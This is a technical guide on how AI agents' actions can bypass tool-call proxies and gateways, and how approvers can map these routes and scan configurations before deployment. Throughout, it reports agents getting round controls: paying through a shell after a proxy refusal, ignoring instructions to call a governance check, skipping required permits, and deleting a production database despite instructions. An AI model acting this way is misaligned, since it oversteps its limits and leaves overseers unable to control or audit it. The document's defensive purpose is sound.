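# Agent actions that bypass a tool-call proxy, and how to find them before deployment

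## Why a proxy controls only the calls sent through it

In an AI agent, a language model picks an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks again. Agents can send email, change records, run code and pay bills, so the organisations that deploy them want an enforcement point, where a control can inspect an action and stop it. The common choice is a tool-call proxy, or gateway, a service between an agent and its tools that records each call sent through it and allows or refuses it. *GatewayBench* (2026) benchmarks seven of these products, including AgentCore from Amazon Web Services.

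A proxy cannot control an action that reaches its target by another route, called a bypass path. Whoever approves an agent for release has to find out whether such paths exist, and the proxy's log can't show this because it records only the calls sent through the proxy.

### The path of one tool call

The harness is the program that runs the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Many harnesses come with built-in tools for shell commands, files and the web. They reach other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for discovering and calling tools provided by separate programs called tool servers. Some tool servers run elsewhere on the network, and others run as local processes on the harness's machine.

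Take an invented agent that handles supplier invoices (all numbers about it are illustrative). It has 12 integrations: a mailbox, a document store, a text-recognition service, the purchase-order database, the supplier register, the accounting ledger, a payment provider, a bank-statement feed, an exchange-rate service, a tax-number lookup, a ticket system and a chat channel where staff approve exceptions. Its harness also has a built-in shell. The design document puts all 12 integrations behind a proxy, with a rule that refuses any payment above €5,000 unless a member of staff has approved it. An invoice for €3,200 arrives, and the agent pays it like this:

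1. The harness sends the model the conversation so far and a list of the tools available.
2. The model produces a tool call, a piece of structured text with the name of a payment tool and its arguments: supplier, amount, date. So far no money has moved.
3. The harness reads that text and turns it into a request. In the July 2026 version of the protocol, as Model Context Protocol (2026) describes it, this can be an ordinary web request whose headers give the method and the tool's name. Each request travels on its own, without a session.
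4. The proxy receives the request and obtains a decision. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference architecture for agents on the container platform Kubernetes, the gateway sends a policy engine the agent, the user, the tool, the arguments and some attributes of the session.
5. If the answer is yes, the proxy forwards the request to the tool server, which calls the payment provider. If it is no, the harness gets an error. The proxy records the decision in both cases.
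6. The result goes back to the harness, which adds it to the conversation.

The harness determines where each tool call goes. If its configuration points the payment tool at the proxy, calls to that tool go through the proxy. But if the model uses the built-in shell, the harness runs the command on its own machine without sending anything to the proxy.

The harness may not check calls itself either. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited the default paths in three widely used toolkits, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, and found that they leave the integrating developer to decide whether to permit a call. In its demonstration, an unguarded framework made an unauthorised payout against a mock payment system, while a deterministic check at the tool-call boundary blocked the identical call.

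### No request, no decision, no record

A tool-call proxy decides whether to allow an action based on the request it receives, and it logs those decisions. If an agent acts without sending a request through the proxy, the proxy can neither refuse the action nor log it.

Suppose the invoice agent tries to pay €8,000 and the proxy blocks the call, but the payment provider's key is stored in a setting that the shell can read. To finish its task, the model writes a short program that calls the provider directly, and the provider makes the payment. The proxy's log shows only the blocked call, so an auditor who reads it will conclude that the control worked.

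So a clean log is no evidence that the agent took no other action, because the log would look the same if the agent had acted by another route. Making the log tamper-evident does not help. Some gateways chain their records with cryptographic hashes to reveal any later edit or deletion, but the hashes cannot reveal an action that was never logged. Only a comparison with the target's own records, here the provider's list of payments, would reveal the €8,000.

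Some designs claim a complete log. *Mandato* (2026), a proxy that checks agents' actions against digitally signed mandates, makes this claim because the tool servers behind it accept sessions only from the proxy's own cryptographic identity. This makes the log complete for those servers, but not for a payment provider that will serve anyone who holds a valid key. *guardscope* (2026), which catalogues the paths an agent's action can take and measures which of them various controls check, likewise reports that gateway designs in general check only the tool-server calls that pass through the gateway.

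Removing a tool from the model's list does not necessarily block its use, though an operator may assume it does. Gateways commonly shape that list, but *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out that a hidden tool that remains callable still needs enforcement on its execution path. The gateway's list also does not cover the built-in tools, which the harness supplies.

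An agent that can run code freely may bypass the proxy without hostile intent, in the course of ordinary programming. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes its own helper function for sending email instead of using the governed email tool. The paper adds that, as of March 2026, most enterprise agents could not run code without restrictions.

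### The reference monitor

This problem arose in computer security half a century ago, when several users first shared one machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for complete analysis and testing. Three years later, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) stated the second requirement as a design principle, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The paper described protection as an impenetrable wall around the object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door.

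A proxy's builders can largely meet two of Anderson's requirements themselves. They can make the proxy easier to verify by keeping its code small and its rules deterministic, and they can protect it from tampering by running it in a separate process or on a separate host where the agent has no credentials to change anything. No feature of the proxy can meet the third requirement, that the proxy is always invoked, because that depends on the harness's configuration, the network, the machine's file system and where keys are stored.

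Papers on proxies tend to mention this condition only briefly. *Causality Laundering* (2026) presents an MCP proxy called ARM and credits it with all three properties, but claims complete mediation only "under the deployment model", in which ARM is the sole link between the model's client and the tool server. The paper assumes this arrangement, so whoever deploys ARM has to ensure it. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of stop and approval controls in agent frameworks, states more directly that one tool path a developer forgets to wrap bypasses the gate, and that this holds for any enforcement point that relies on placement.

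Even the people who build a gateway can miscount the paths it needs to cover. *Governed MCP*, which puts its gateway inside an operating-system kernel, originally claimed, based on its design, that all 123 paths were mediated. A test program later enumerated the reachable paths on the running system and found 59, of which 43 were mediated. The current version of *Governed MCP* (2026) withdraws the original claim and discloses six system-call paths that still have no gate.

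Two remarks in Anderson's report apply almost unchanged to tool-call proxies. Anderson thought that a secure database query system was feasible on the hardware of the day, provided that users had only the facilities of the query system and could not do general programming. A harness with a built-in shell lets the agent do general programming. Anderson also wrote that any programs that run without the check become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. By that standard, an organisation that leaves the invoice agent's shell outside the proxy has made the shell a security component, and a general-purpose shell that takes its commands from a language model could hardly meet those requirements.

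A trial period may not expose the gap. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that unwanted access paths go unnoticed in normal use because it seldom includes attempts at improper access. The invoice agent may run for weeks without the proxy refusing a call, and so have no reason to try the shell.

### A route and the authority to use it

An action that bypasses the proxy can do harm only if it has a route to its target, such as an open network connection or a folder the agent can write to, and authority that the target accepts. For an outside service, that authority is usually a key, a token or a password. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that, when presented, is accepted as proof that the presenter may have access. A payment key works in much the same way, except that anyone who can read it can copy it. The provider checks the key and pays, but a valid key doesn't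 show whether the request came through the proxy.

The direct payment of €8,000 fails if the agent lacks either the key or a network route to the provider. An agent with a shell and an open network but no key will reach the provider and get an authentication error. An agent with the key but no route can't connect, because an egress control (a network rule that limits which destinations a process can reach) blocks it. Both remedies are found in proxy designs. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* pairs its gateway with a rule restricting the destinations open to the agent's containers, while *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* keeps the credential for the target system on the other side of the boundary from the agent.

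The two remedies are not interchangeable, though. A key that the agent can read may leave through a permitted channel, such as the body of an email, and then work from another machine where no egress control applies. Some targets require no key, so the agent needs only a route to them. For example, it can do whatever the operating system lets the harness's process do to files on its machine, and an outsider's website will accept any confidential data sent to it.

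A posture scan, which examines the agent's code, configuration and environment before release, therefore looks for both uncontrolled integrations and exposed credentials. Uncontrolled integrations are connections that the proxy does not govern, so they give the agent a route around it. Exposed credentials give the agent authority to act, because the agent or code it runs can read and use them directly. Either finding is worth recording even without the other, since a later configuration change could add the one that is missing.

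### A strong gateway and its limit

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks agents' tool calls, and acknowledges the limits of its control. A model cannot verify who wrote the text it reads, so anyone who gets text in front of it can pose as its owner. To address this, aiAuthZ attaches a cryptographic signature to each user message, covering the user's identity, the session, a hash of the content, a single-use random number and the time. Every tool call must cite the most recent verified message. The gateway looks up that message's sender and applies a policy in three stages, covering the sender's role, the call's arguments (file paths, web addresses, recipients, write sizes) and a rate limit. The policy and keys are stored on a host that the agent has no credentials for.

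Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios adapted from a red-teaming study of live agents, running each scenario five times at different sampling temperatures. A scenario counted as an attempt if the model emitted the dangerous tool call in any of the five runs. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight scenarios. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each refused three, and Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the set, refused four. With the gateway in place, no attack reached the tool for any of the 15 models.

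That zero applies only to calls routed through the gateway. Kodathala ran the gateway's policy engine on the calls that the models had emitted, with the caller fixed as someone other than the owner. The policy denies that caller the tools each attack needs, so the engine blocked every attack. Kodathala concedes that this result follows directly from the policy and says it is valuable because it is the same for every model, which is a fair point. But every dangerous call in this set-up went to the policy engine. If a model attempts the attack in a share *a* of scenarios, and a share *c* of those attempts reach a gateway that blocks them all, then the attack succeeds in a share *a*(1 − *c*) of scenarios. The experiment set *c* to 1. GPT-5.5 attempted half the attacks, so if a quarter of its attempts had gone through a shell instead (an illustrative figure), 12.5% of the attacks would have succeeded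 even with the gateway blocking every call it received.

In a real deployment, *c* depends on coverage, the share of an agent's possible actions that cross an enforcement point, and on what the agent does after a refusal. Kaptein and colleagues warn that constraints can push agents toward unanticipated paths. Kodathala's results include a case where this seems likely. On the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks on agents, the gateway used a list of known payees to block all seven attacker-directed calls from two models. The same list blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the models' success on ordinary tasks dropped from 100% to 80%. An invoice agent would meet that refusal whenever it tried to pay a new supplier's first bill.

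In end-to-end tests with two harnesses, Kodathala connected the gateway but left the harnesses' own shell, file and web tools switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action, and the gateway received no request about it. This is the paper's most important finding for anyone approving an agent, though it takes up only one sentence of the introduction. Kodathala gives no number of trials, so we can't tell how often this happens, but the result shows that a harness connected to a gateway won't necessarily use it. The paper doesn't explain the model's choice. The most likely explanation is that two of the available tools could do the job and the model picked one of them.

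Kodathala holds the deployer responsible for closing this gap and offers three mitigations: a configuration checker, a locked-down network, and a credential broker. The broker is a service that holds secrets and adds them to a call only after the call has passed authorisation.

### Telling the agent to use the proxy

It would be much easier to add a line to the agent's standing instructions telling it to send every action through the proxy and never use the shell for payments. Several people have tried something similar.

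In *openclaw gatewaystack governance*, the notes to a plugin for the OpenClaw harness, the developer davidcrowe describes starting with written instructions. These told two Anthropic models, Haiku and Sonnet, to call a governance check before every tool call, but both ignored them and called the tools directly. This was an informal test by someone promoting an alternative. Meiklejohn (2026), who had less to gain from the result, describes a similar failure in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*. Meiklejohn required coding agents to file a permit with each proposed change, said in bold type that the permit was not optional paperwork, and added an automated check. The agents skipped the permit, broke it or went around it nine times. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls relying on such instructions "Pretty Please" policy enforcement and cites a coding agent that deleted a production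 database despite clear instructions to change nothing.

These are anecdotes, and newer models may well follow such an instruction more reliably. Suppose the invoice agent obeys it 999 times in 1,000 and takes 400 actions a day. It would still bypass the proxy about once every two and a half days, without leaving an entry in the proxy's log. The rate would also vary, because the agent reads documents from outsiders, and any of them can contain text that contradicts the instruction. Kaptein and colleagues point out that prompting makes bad paths less probable but provides no mechanism to stop an action the agent attempts.

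The instruction is still worth writing because it takes almost no effort and probably reduces accidental bypasses, where the agent has two tools for the same job and no reason to prefer the governed one. But the agent can still use the shell and read the key, so the approver should count both as open findings.

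## Listing the routes by which an agent can act

An approver can find the invoice agent's shell by reading its design document. A scheduled job, a helper program on the same machine, or a script that keeps running after the agent has moved on to the next invoice is easier to miss, because nobody thinks of it as an integration. The approver therefore starts by listing every route through which the agent can have an effect, including those nobody intends it to use.

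*guardscope* lists 15 action paths, drawn from the routes that actions take in real harnesses. The researchers and two AI models each proposed a list, reviewed the others' proposals and agreed on a common one. This procedure doesn't guarantee a complete list, so an approver should treat the 15 as a minimum.

### Fifteen paths in nine families

The examples here come from the invoice agent and are illustrative.

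- Inside the harness process: the harness may run a function whose effect stays in memory, such as adding up the lines of an invoice. The harness process may also read or write a file or open a connection itself, for instance to save an invoice to disk. *guardscope* calls this second path a direct-origin operation.
- Spawned processes: the harness starts another program, such as a command that unpacks a zipped attachment, and waits for it to finish. A program can also outlive the tool call that started it, like a script that goes on watching a folder for new invoices.
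- Network connections: a script fetches today's exchange rate from a website without using any tool server. Or it contacts a program on the same machine, such as a local database or a helper that passes requests on to other systems.
- Calls to networked tool servers: the harness sends a payment request over HTTP, the ordinary web protocol. A typical gateway handles this path.
- Calls to local tool servers: the harness starts a text-recognition program as a child process and exchanges messages with it through the program's standard input and output (stdio). Some local servers use a different local channel, such as a Unix socket.
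- Nested calls: a supplier-check function inside the harness calls the tax-number tool server, so one visible action contains a second.
- Delegation: the agent hands a batch of disputed invoices to a sub-agent, which may or may not send its calls the same way.
- Deferred execution: the agent gives the machine's scheduler a job, such as sending payment reminders on Friday, and the scheduler runs it later.
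- Channels without a tool call: the harness may act on the model's plain text, as the coding assistant Aider does when it parses a reply for file edits. It may fetch a document from a tool server through an MCP operation other than a tool call. And a tool server may send a request back to the harness, such as a question for the user.

When a program acts matters as much as who started it. If the harness waits for a shell command to finish, *guardscope* counts everything the command does as part of the call that the harness checked. A background script keeps running after the call returns, and no tool-call check applies to what it does from then on. A scheduled job is even harder to trace because its process does not descend from the harness.

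Requests that tool servers initiate are becoming less of a concern because Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* ends support for them. According to Model Context Protocol's explanation for Python developers, the server instead returns a result that specifies the input it needs, and the client then retries the call. This exchange uses the same channel as the tool call, so a gateway can inspect it. Connections using an older protocol version may still allow server-initiated requests, so the approver should record each server's version.

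### Eight places to put a control

*guardscope* sorts controls into eight placements. The first is a baseline with no control. Three others put a gateway in front of the harness's tool servers. The simplest of these routes only calls to networked tool servers through the gateway. The second adds an egress control that blocks direct outgoing connections by default, and the third also routes calls to local tool servers through the gateway.

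Three other placements work inside the harness: its own permission system, that system combined with a gateway, and a policy engine that checks each call as the harness dispatches it. The last is in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests to open a file, start a process or use the network.

An action is checked if its channel crosses an enforcement point. It is prevented if something outside the policy, such as an egress control, blocks the channel. If neither is true, the action bypasses the policy. For some combinations of path and enforcement point placement, the outcome depends on how the system is configured. For example, a sub-agent's calls cross the gateway only if the sub-agent is configured to use it.

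The table reduces *guardscope*'s grid to four placements. These are results of design analysis, and the experiment below tested only some of them.

| Path | Gateway, networked tool servers only | Gateway, local tool servers too, plus egress control | Harness permissions | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function with effects only in memory | bypassed | bypassed | checked | bypassed |
| Direct-origin operation | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
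| Subprocess | bypassed | bypassed | checked | checked |
| Background process | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Direct network connection | bypassed | prevented | bypassed | checked |
| Program on the same machine | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Networked tool server | checked | checked | checked | checked |
| Local tool server, stdio | bypassed | checked | checked | checked |
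| Local tool server, other channel | bypassed | checked | checked | checked |
| Nested tool-server call | depends | depends | bypassed | checked |
| Sub-agent | depends | depends | depends | checked |
| Scheduled job | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | depends |
| Action on the model's text | bypassed | depends | bypassed | checked |
| Protocol operation other than a tool call | depends | depends | bypassed | checked |
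| Request from a tool server | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Paths checked | 1 | 3 | 5 | 13 |

For mediation to be complete, every row in a column would need to be "checked" or "prevented", and no column meets that standard. The gateway for networked tool servers checks one of 15 paths. Many organisations will have this gateway, since gateways formed the largest group when *guardscope* classified existing products.

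Five paths escape every check placed below the kernel: direct-origin operations, background processes, programs on the same machine, scheduled jobs and requests from tool servers. Adding a gateway to the harness's permission checks does not catch any of them, because the permission checks already cover five other paths, including all three that a gateway can check. An egress control may still limit the damage. If it covers the whole machine, it should block a background script from reaching the payment provider just as it would block any other process.

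Some cells in the grid are debatable. *guardscope* gives the file tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, as an example of direct-origin operations, which the grid marks as escaping the harness's permissions. But according to Anthropic's documentation, these tools follow the harness's permission rules, so the harness does decide whether to allow a file write. The full grid also marks nested calls as "depends" for a gateway alone and "bypassed" for a gateway combined with harness permissions, although adding permissions doesn't remove the gateway. An approver should use the grid as a starting point and trace each path in the agent under review.

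For a particular product, *guardscope* predicts the results from source code. Its static stage first establishes how the product can be deployed, whether it enforces rules or only observes, and which kinds of action it can parse. For each path, it then works out what the product would have to intercept and looks for code that does so. It labels the path checkable, not checkable, conditional or uncertain, and cites the source file that supports the label. An approver could reasonably ask a vendor for a document with the same information. *guardscope* classified most products from their documentation, without running them.

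### More paths, less to inspect

A kernel-level control has file paths, network addresses and a record of which process started which, but these are not enough to enforce the invoice agent's €5,000 rule. Payments of €3,200 and €8,000 both appear as a connection to the provider's address. The gateway can compare the amount with the limit because it receives the body of each request, and the harness's permission system has the tool's name, its arguments and the context of the session. A kernel-level control also picks up events from unrelated processes on the machine, which someone has to separate from the agent's.

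*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a kernel-level control for agents and gives figures for both sides of this trade-off. The paper examines 1,361 policies for coding agents, collected from 64 software projects. By its analysis, checks on operating-system events could enforce 45% of them. Another 38% required inspecting file contents, and the remaining 17% concerned matters such as reasoning or style, which leave no trace in the system. So a kernel-level control might reach 13 of 15 paths and still leave more than half of the policies unenforced, at least for coding agents.

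Monitoring from the kernel can also show what happens after a tool starts. Zheng and colleagues replayed 190 sequences of coding-agent actions, 114 of which broke a rule. Three controls that judge tool calls detected 34–40% of the violations, while ActPlane, the researchers' own kernel-level system, detected 77%. The difference came mainly from violations inside a script or behind an innocuous-looking command, where the tool call reveals little. Although the researchers were testing their own system, the direction of the result is what one would expect from where the controls are placed.

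ActPlane did worse when the effect occurred elsewhere. Without a control, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks, and ActPlane stopped 78 of those. The 28 misses included harmful chat messages, unsafe file contents and changes made inside a separate service, such as an edit to its database. Changing a supplier's bank details would fall into this last group, so the invoice agent would still need a control that can read the request.

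### The experiment

To test the grid, *guardscope* replayed 15 fixed actions through Pi, a real harness. Seven were calls to networked or local tool servers. The other eight wrote files, started processes, accessed credentials or made direct network connections. No language model took part, so every placement was tested on the same actions, but the results don't measure how often an agent would choose one route over another.

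Each control recorded its decisions, and a sensor called Tracee separately recorded events in the host's kernel. The researchers treated the kernel record as the truth about what had happened. If an action appeared there without a matching decision, it counted as having bypassed the control. A denial counted only if the denied action had left no trace in the kernel record. Before each run, the software sent one action that the control had to refuse, and it proceeded only after the refusal appeared in the log. This prevented a control that was still starting up from being mistaken for one with gaps.

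The test used a gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. In the simplest placement, the gateway recorded decisions only for the networked tool calls. The egress control then blocked both direct network connections, and when local tool servers were routed through the gateway, it checked their calls too. Harness permissions and the gateway together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any decision.

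ActPlane, the control used for the kernel placement, also checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and killing one process as it started. It missed all seven tool calls and one direct network message sent over UDP, a protocol that needs no connection. *guardscope* attributes the misses to ActPlane's hooks, the points in the kernel where it intercepts events, because a kernel-level control can check a channel only if it has a hook there. The figure of 13 paths is therefore the maximum for the kernel placement, and a particular product may check far fewer.

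*guardscope* says its runs confirmed the derived outcomes under every placement. That seems overstated for the kernel, where the grid marks calls to both kinds of tool server as checked but both bypassed the check in the run. ActPlane also failed to load on two other versions of the Linux kernel, so anyone considering this type of control should test it on the version used in production.

Harness permissions with a gateway checked the seven tool calls, and ActPlane checked seven of the eight other actions. Together they should miss only the UDP message. The egress control would probably block that message, since it blocked both direct network actions in its own run. *guardscope* did not test that combination.

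The researchers chose the mix of actions, and a different mix would give a different fraction, so it would be a mistake to use seven out of 15, or 47%, as the share *c* in the previous section's formula. Most of the evidence also comes from one harness, Pi. The researchers tested the second, OpenClaw, only with the simplest gateway placement, where its counts matched Pi's.

The workload exercised four of the 15 paths: direct-origin operations, direct network connections, calls to networked tool servers, and calls to stdio tool servers. The outcomes for the other 11, including every cell marked "depends", come from design analysis alone.

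### Why starting a process came out both ways

The grid lists subprocesses as checked by harness permissions, yet in the runs every process that the workload started bypassed them. *guardscope* doesn't explain the discrepancy, but its list of exercised paths suggests a reason. In the grid, the model makes a tool call to run a shell command, and the harness checks its permissions before starting the subprocess. That path isn't among the four that the workload exercised. The processes in the runs were therefore most likely direct-origin operations, in which code already running inside the harness started a program without a tool call for the permissions to check.

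The entry "the agent can run programs" is too coarse for an approver, because each way of starting a program is a separate route and needs its own entry. Suppose the invoice agent uses a program to unpack attachments. If the model asks for it through the shell tool, the harness can allow or block the call. If a plug-in starts the same program on its own whenever an email arrives, there is no call for the harness to allow or block.

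Even when a person or rule checks the shell call, the check may not cover everything the call runs. Approving "run the month-end script" approves whatever the script contains at that moment, and the agent may have edited it an hour earlier. In ActPlane's comparison, the controls that checked tool calls missed most violations of this type.

### What "checked" leaves open

An action counts as checked once it crosses an enforcement point, even if the decision made there is wrong. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* acknowledges that the toolkit used in the experiment allows every action by default if no policy is loaded, and that its dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". If a developer installed the toolkit but forgot the policy files, it would refuse none of the agent's tool calls, yet all of them would count as checked.

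Microsoft also points out that two permitted actions can do harm together. An agent that may read a database and post to a chat channel can publish the customer list, because the toolkit approves each step separately. The invoice agent could do the same with its supplier register and mailbox. The toolkit's log records what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded.

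### A firewall around one tool

Vendors' documentation often contains the information an approver needs, though rarely under a heading about bypass paths. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which writes code and submits it for review, runs behind a firewall that limits its internet access by default. When the firewall blocks a request, it adds a warning to the agent's proposed change that lists the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. According to GitHub, the firewall applies only to processes that the agent starts through its built-in Bash tool, which runs shell commands. It does not cover MCP tool servers or processes started by the setup steps that prepare the agent's environment.

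In *guardscope*'s terms, the firewall can prevent a direct network connection from a shell command, but an MCP server's connection bypasses it. This gap can exist before anyone adds an integration, because GitHub configures some MCP servers by default. The 15 paths don't include setup steps. These steps run as part of the environment, so an approver could easily leave them out of a list of what the agent does. If the agent can change the file that defines them, that file is also a route.

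GitHub also limits the firewall to its own hosted build environment, warns that sophisticated attacks may get past it, and says it "should not be considered a comprehensive security solution". The firewall is still useful because it covers common cases, and an approver who has read its limits knows which routes need another control.

Other products have similar boundaries. The sandbox for Claude Code restricts shell commands and the processes they start, but it does not cover Claude Code's file and web tools, local MCP servers or hooks (commands that run automatically at set points). The sandbox is off by default, and if it is on but cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has changed a setting. In its guidance on Claude Code, the University of Vermont describes the file tools and the shell as two paths to the same files and warns that a control on one does not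 automatically cover the other. According to OpenAI's documentation, the cloud version of its coding agent Codex has a setup phase that can use the network before the agent's phase begins.

The boundary can also differ between products with nearly the same name. GitHub (2026) announced in October that sandboxing for Copilot on developers' own machines can include local MCP servers "where supported". The cloud agent's firewall is a separate product, but an approver who read only the announcement might assume the cloud agent has the same protection. The list should therefore name the exact product, version and place where the agent runs.

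### A list to fill in

The table below turns the 15 paths into questions and adds one question about setup. The middle column gives provisional answers for the invoice agent, taken from its design document and an interview with its developer (all illustrative). The same questions can be used for another agent, but the other two columns would need to be replaced.

Each use of a path should have its own row. Three scripts that make direct connections need three rows, because a later fix may cover one and miss the others. The list at this stage should be based on the developer's answers and the configuration, not the proxy's log.

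The list should record which machine each connection starts from. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* distinguishes MCP connections that start in the customer's environment from those that start in OpenAI's service. An egress control on the customer's network can limit the first kind but not the second.

An entry can be "checked" only if you can name the enforcement point and what it inspects, and "prevented" only if you can name the block. "None" also needs a reason, such as a setting that switches the feature off. Everything else is "unknown", and many unknowns are normal in a first draft.

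| Question | Invoice agent so far | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Which functions run inside the harness and change only its memory? | Adds up invoice lines | Bypassed; no outside effect |
| Which files and connections can the harness process open itself? | Saves invoices to a working folder | Unknown: does a permission rule apply? |
| Which commands and scripts can the agent run? | Any, through the built-in shell | Bypassed |
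| Can a process keep running after its tool call returns? | Yes, nothing stops it | Bypassed |
| Which outside addresses can code on the machine reach directly? | Developer unsure | Unknown |
| Which databases, sockets or helper programs are on the same machine? | Developer unsure | Unknown |
| Which networked tool servers does it use, and through what? | All 12 integrations through the proxy, according to the design document | Checked, if the configuration agrees |
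| Which tool servers run as local processes? | Text recognition, according to the developer | Unknown: contradicts the design document |
| Do functions in the harness call tool servers themselves? | Supplier check calls the tax-number lookup | Unknown: does it use the proxy? |
| Can the agent start or call other agents? | None; feature switched off | No route while it stays off |
| Can it submit jobs to a scheduler, service or container system? | The machine has a scheduler | Unknown: may the harness's account use it? |
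| Does the harness act on the model's text without a tool call? | Writes a daily summary to a file | Bypassed |
| Does it fetch documents or prompts from tool servers outside tool calls? | Reads templates from the document store | Unknown: does the proxy evaluate these requests? |
| Can tool servers send requests back, and under which protocol version? | Two servers use an older version | Unknown |
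| What runs before the agent starts, and who can change it? | An installation script with open network access | Bypassed |

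## Scanning for integrations the proxy does not govern

The invoice agent's list still has eight entries marked "unknown". Its most reassuring entry, that all 12 integrations go through the proxy, comes from a design document. An approver can settle several of these by reading the files that define the agent and comparing every connection in them with the proxy's register. The scan has five steps:

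1. Collect the files that define the agent, as they will be on the machine where it runs.
2. Extract every integration, including scripts and libraries that nobody declared as a tool.
3. Normalise names and addresses, so that one connection written in two ways counts once and two connections with the same name count twice.
4. Subtract the integrations registered with the proxy. Those left over are the uncontrolled integrations.
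5. Check whether the agent can also reach the registered ones directly.

### Collecting the files

A scan can start with the agent's repository, but the repository rarely defines all of the agent's integrations. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes five ordinary sources of tool servers: a private entry for one user in one project, a project file shared with the team, an entry covering all of one user's projects, plug-ins, and connectors attached to the user's claude.ai account. The project file is meant for version control, but the two kinds of user entry are stored in the user's home directory. An application that embeds Claude Code can also register a tool server in its own code, without listing it in any configuration file.

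The approver should therefore collect files from the machine or container image that will run in production, under the account that the agent will use. Running the harness's own command for listing its tool servers also helps. If the list includes a server that the approver can't trace to the collected files, the approver has missed a source.

The table lists where to look, with illustrative results for the invoice agent. A skill (third row) is a set of instructions for one kind of task, often with scripts attached.

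| What to read | What it can reveal | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harness settings | Which built-in tools are on, and which plug-ins the harness loads | Shell is on |
| Tool-server declarations | The address of each networked server and the command that starts each local one | Nine servers, two of them local |
| Skills | Attached scripts, and tools the skill approves in advance | A month-end skill with a helper script |
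| Hooks | Commands the harness runs without a tool call from the model | One, which only writes a timestamp |
| Sub-agent definitions | Other agents with tools of their own | None |
| Permission grants | Commands the agent may run without anyone's approval | Any Python program |
| Client libraries | Code that calls an outside service directly | The helper script uses the payment provider's library |
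| Scheduled jobs | Programs that run outside a session, perhaps with other settings | A nightly job that starts the harness |

### Extracting the integrations

Tool-server declarations are the easiest to extract because they have a fixed format, though the format differs between harnesses. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner that reads nine of these formats along with the agent's Python code. On a benchmark of 22 samples with 42 known flaws, the scanner found 40 and raised six false alarms. Semgrep and Bandit, two general-purpose code scanners, found 10 and 11 respectively. Neither found any of the flaws in MCP configuration, because they treat configuration files as plain data.

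The researchers built the benchmark themselves, and it measures whether a scanner finds flaws, not whether it produces a complete inventory. An approver needs the inventory to include every declaration for a tool server, even those without flaws.

Client libraries take more work to find, since nothing distinguishes a payment library from any other code. The approver can start with the list of packages the agent's code installs, pick out those that contact an outside service, and search the code for each use. The search should also cover plain web requests, because a script can call a provider without a client library.

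Permission grants don't add integrations, but they determine how much the agent can do with the shell unsupervised. The invoice agent's grant lets it run any Python program, so it can run the helper script without anyone approving the command. Restricting the web tool to certain sites wouldn't help. Anthropic points out that in Claude Code, an allowed shell can still reach any address.

### Matching connections instead of names

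A tool server's name does not reliably identify the server. Anthropic warns administrators that users choose the name and can call any server "github", so it advises matching servers by address or launch command.

Two entries can also share a name. The project file might have a "ledger" entry that points at the proxy, while a developer has a private "ledger" entry with the ledger server's own address, perhaps added for debugging. Claude Code uses the private entry, so the agent calls the ledger directly. An approver who compares names would miss this, because "ledger" appears in both the project file and the proxy's register.

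Anthropic documents how Claude Code decides whether two web addresses lead to the same server, and its rules are a reasonable standard for any scan. Claude Code ignores capitalization in the host name, a trailing slash and an explicit default port, but treats an address with a different path, query string or non-default port as a different server. An address may also contain a variable that the harness fills in when it starts. The approver has to work out the address using production values, because test values could lead to another machine.

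For a local server, the approver compares the full launch command, with every argument in order. The record should also include the environment variables, because some can change what code a program loads at start-up. Anthropic's own matching ignores these variables.

### Subtracting what the proxy governs

The approver removes an integration from the list only if the harness connects to the proxy's address and the proxy has a registration for the integration's server. Governing the same service isn't enough. For example, the payment provider is registered with the invoice agent's proxy, but the helper script connects directly to the provider, so the script stays on the list. If the approver removed every integration whose service is registered, the results would omit the script's connection, which is the most dangerous one.

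The scan of the invoice agent finds 12 integrations, of which seven are registered. The design document also gives a total of 12, but the match is a coincidence because the document counted services, and some tool servers offer several. One server for the finance system covers the purchase-order database, the supplier register and the accounting ledger. Another covers the payment provider and the bank-statement feed. The mailbox, document store, exchange-rate service, ticket system and chat channel have one server each. An approver who compared only the totals would have found no discrepancy.

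The other five are uncontrolled:

- The text-recognition server runs as a local process, as the developer said.
- The tax-number lookup is also a local process, which the developer had not mentioned. This settles an earlier unknown: when the supplier check calls the lookup, the call does not cross the proxy.
- The built-in shell came with the harness, and nobody registered it because nobody had added it.
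- The payment library is in a helper script attached to the month-end skill. A developer wrote the script to reissue failed payments before the proxy existed.
- The nightly job starts the harness at 2 a.m. to match payments against bank statements. Its settings file is older than the proxy and gives the bank server's own address.

If the harness works like Claude Code, anyone who can edit the project file could also give the nightly job a new tool server without approval. When a person starts a session, Claude Code asks for approval before it uses a tool server from that file. In a non-interactive run it can't show that prompt, and according to Anthropic it loads those servers without asking.

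### Servers that answer without the proxy

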